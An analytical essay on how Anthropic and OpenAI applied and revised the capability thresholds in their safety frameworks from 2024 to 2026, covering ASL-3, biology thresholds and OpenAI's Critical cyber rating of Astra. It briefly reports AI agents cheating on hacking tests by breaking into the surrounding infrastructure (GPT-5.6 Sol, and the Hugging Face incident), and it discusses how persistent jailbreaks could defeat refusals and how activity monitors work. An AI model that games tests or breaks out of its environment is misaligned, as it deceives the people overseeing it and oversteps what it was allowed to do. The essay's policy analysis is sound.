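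Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model was above the threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. A rule that required proof of danger would probably have let Anthropic release Opus 4 with the ordinary safeguards.

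The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started on them early. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, it outlined four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls, which let Anthropic relax the safeguards for customers it has vetted.
- Classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time and can block them.
- Slower, more thorough monitoring after the conversation.
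- A rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

This is good evidence for the Frontier Model Forum's argument that setting a threshold in advance gives a developer time to build what it will need.

Anthropic kept the threshold but relaxed the security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it amended a footnote that listed the attackers its ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee who decided alone to steal the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it is hard for any company to defend against a capable engineer whose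 job requires access to the model.

Anthropic still uses this threshold. In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, it classified Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold. The current text omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2024 text included, but it still describes help given to a beginner.

### The revised threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has changed its second biological threshold more. When Anthropic added it in March 2025, it said the threshold covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By July 2026, the threshold covered models that could replace the world-leading specialist whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would otherwise need to design and spread a new biological agent.

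Between those dates, Anthropic fully rewrote the framework in February 2026 and revised this threshold on 26 May, so some of the differences may not come from the May revision. Anthropic briefly explained that the May revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

A model could cross either the 2025 or the 2026 threshold without crossing the other. A model that halved the time a government laboratory needed to stabilise an agent might give it substantial uplift, even if the laboratory already employed specialists. That model might cross the 2025 threshold but not the 2026 one, which requires help all the way from design to release. A model that replaced the one scientist a wealthy terrorist group couldn't recruit would cross the 2026 threshold, although it might add little to a state programme that already had such a scientist.

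The change of actor is defensible because many more groups could raise a few million dollars than could run a state weapons programme, and governments can often deter other governments. The newer text is also more specific about the team and the tasks, which makes it easier to test. However, a model must be able to do more before any new safeguard applies.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached this second threshold. An outsider can't tell from that result whether the model would also have been below the 2025 version.

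### OpenAI's High thresholds

OpenAI changed its list of dangers before its models reached any of the current High thresholds. The first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included persuasion. A model would be Critical if it could produce content that convinced almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion in 2024. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not have released a model that was still High after safeguards.

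In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can strengthen the requirements for the categories it keeps while dropping another.

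OpenAI kept the biology threshold when a model approached it. In June 2025 it announced that its models were getting close to High and described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as its first High model in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution, as Anthropic had with Opus 4, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using automated monitors to check its conversations.

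In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It used refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse, and says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since.

A fixed threshold is more protective than its text suggests if a developer acts before the evidence is conclusive. But acting early doesn't settle whether the model reached the threshold. Once OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High, it had less reason to pay for a trial large enough to find out.

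### Astra and the Critical threshold

In April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met it.

OpenAI gave the first warning on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said that evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. The post stated the threshold in the same terms as the 2025 framework.

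By 1 September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer underneath. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

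The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert assessments that OpenAI described involved only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two systems are not "many", but it didn't, which is the best evidence so far that a company will apply a fixed threshold to a valuable product. The label may also have helped OpenAI commercially, because it is a sign to security firms that the product is powerful.

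#### The safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against attackers using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. On a set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but persistence could still defeat a safeguard of this kind. If an attacker tried ten jailbreaks, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

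$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring that could stop an attacker even if the model doesn't refuse.

To test Astra's conduct, OpenAI gave it very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where it could cheat by breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had cheated in much the same way. Astra could still misbehave in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

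OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during development. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't.

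#### How much development stopped

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted only part of its work. On 7 August, it paused the internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says the two-week pause came in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

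OpenAI could argue that this complied with the rule, because it specified the new controls when it announced that Astra might be Critical. But on that reading, the length of the halt depends on how quickly the company can write a standard. The 2025 framework had set the threshold in advance but left the safeguards for this level open, so OpenAI chose them while a model was waiting for release.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing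 their own weaknesses, even though the safeguards are supposed to protect these organisations.

### The Preparedness Framework rewrite

By August, OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI said the revision would unify its safeguards across training and deployment, and take better account of what future models can do and where they operate.

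The framework also has no cybersecurity level above Critical, so more dangerous successors to Astra would get the same rating. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for its predecessor, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026).

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* page listed none among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. The 2021 baseline for biology therefore still applies. OpenAI had said in May 2026, in its separate framework for legal compliance, that it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework.

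OpenAI's recent announcements suggest that the new rules may rely less on thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those produced by aviation and nuclear companies, which uses evidence to argue in detail that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

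OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a similar process for a model's whole development. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

Under these rules, the developer must show that every frontier model is safe enough, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. This would have helped with the Hugging Face incident, which involved models below Critical during an internal test. It would also avoid running out of levels. But someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a company can lower that standard without changing a published definition. A safety case could also contain any of the comparisons discussed so far, including an argument that a rival's model is just as dangerous.

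In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

It is also unclear who at OpenAI will apply the new rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the first Critical finding. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

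### No known use of a competitor clause

No developer seems to have publicly used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Any use should be visible, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both call for some public disclosure.

OpenAI may have had an opportunity to relax its safeguards. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as OpenAI's first High cyber model. GLM-5.2 may therefore have been near the High threshold, without enforceable safeguards. OpenAI still kept strengthening its own safeguards. It probably had little reason to relax them, because its newest models were well ahead of anything attackers could download, and loosening the filters on those models would have increased the overall risk.

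Rivals may have had influence even though there is no public case of it. Anthropic used other developers' conduct as its main argument for rewriting its whole policy in 2026, and OpenAI's internal advisory group can apparently take rivals' models into account without announcing it.

### Learning or giving way

The developers may have revised the rules because they had learned more about which abilities are dangerous, or because the old rules had become burdensome to follow.

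| Decision | Position of the models at the time | Effect on the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns its replication threshold into a checkpoint, October 2024 | Below the threshold in published tests | Looser |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | One level below High | Looser |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Opus 4 would need ASL-3 eight days later | Looser |
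| Anthropic replaces its entry-level researcher test, February 2026 | Hard to show that Opus 4.6 was below it | Looser, but with little immediate effect |
| Anthropic revises its novel weapons threshold, May 2026 | No model publicly above it | Unclear |
| OpenAI applies its High and Critical thresholds, 2025–2026 | Reached, or impossible to rule out | Unchanged |

Developers mostly revised thresholds that their models hadn't yet crossed but might cross next. That is when they have the strongest commercial reason to move a threshold, but also when they study it most closely and are most likely to find mistakes in it. The timing of a revision therefore can't show by itself whether the developer was responding to commercial pressure or correcting a mistake.

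The entry-level researcher test shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. From October 2024, one way for a model to cross Anthropic's AI research threshold was to be able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was difficult to rule this out for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced the test, and by July the test referred to the entire research staff. This looks like giving way, but crossing the old threshold would have required fairly little extra work from Anthropic at that stage. The main new duty was to write a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to publish similar reports on sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

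Anthropic's change to the replication checkpoint is the clearest example of a developer revising a threshold because of what it had learned. Anthropic gave a specific reason that outsiders could dispute, and no model had exceeded the threshold in its published tests. The reason given for the novel weapons revision is too brief to judge in the same way.

A few revisions made the rules stricter, as one would expect if the developers were changing them only because they had learned more about the danger. Anthropic added its threshold for state weapons programmes in March 2025, and OpenAI extended its monitoring well beyond its level before the Hugging Face incident. But the changes that loosened the required safeguards are harder to explain this way. Narrowing the list of insiders made Anthropic's security standard easier to meet without reducing the danger from a dishonest employee. The same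 is true of the less demanding safeguards that version 3.0 planned for novel weapons.

Developers have therefore generally kept to fixed thresholds once models reached them, mostly where they already had suitable safeguards or could build them within weeks. The pressure has had more effect on what developers promise to do after a threshold is reached. With Astra, for example, OpenAI applied the threshold as written but interpreted the required halt loosely.

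Developers could make future revisions much easier to judge by testing the next model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If Opus 5.5 had been below both versions of the novel weapons threshold, the May revision would have made no difference to its release. If it had crossed only the older one, readers would know what the revision had allowed.
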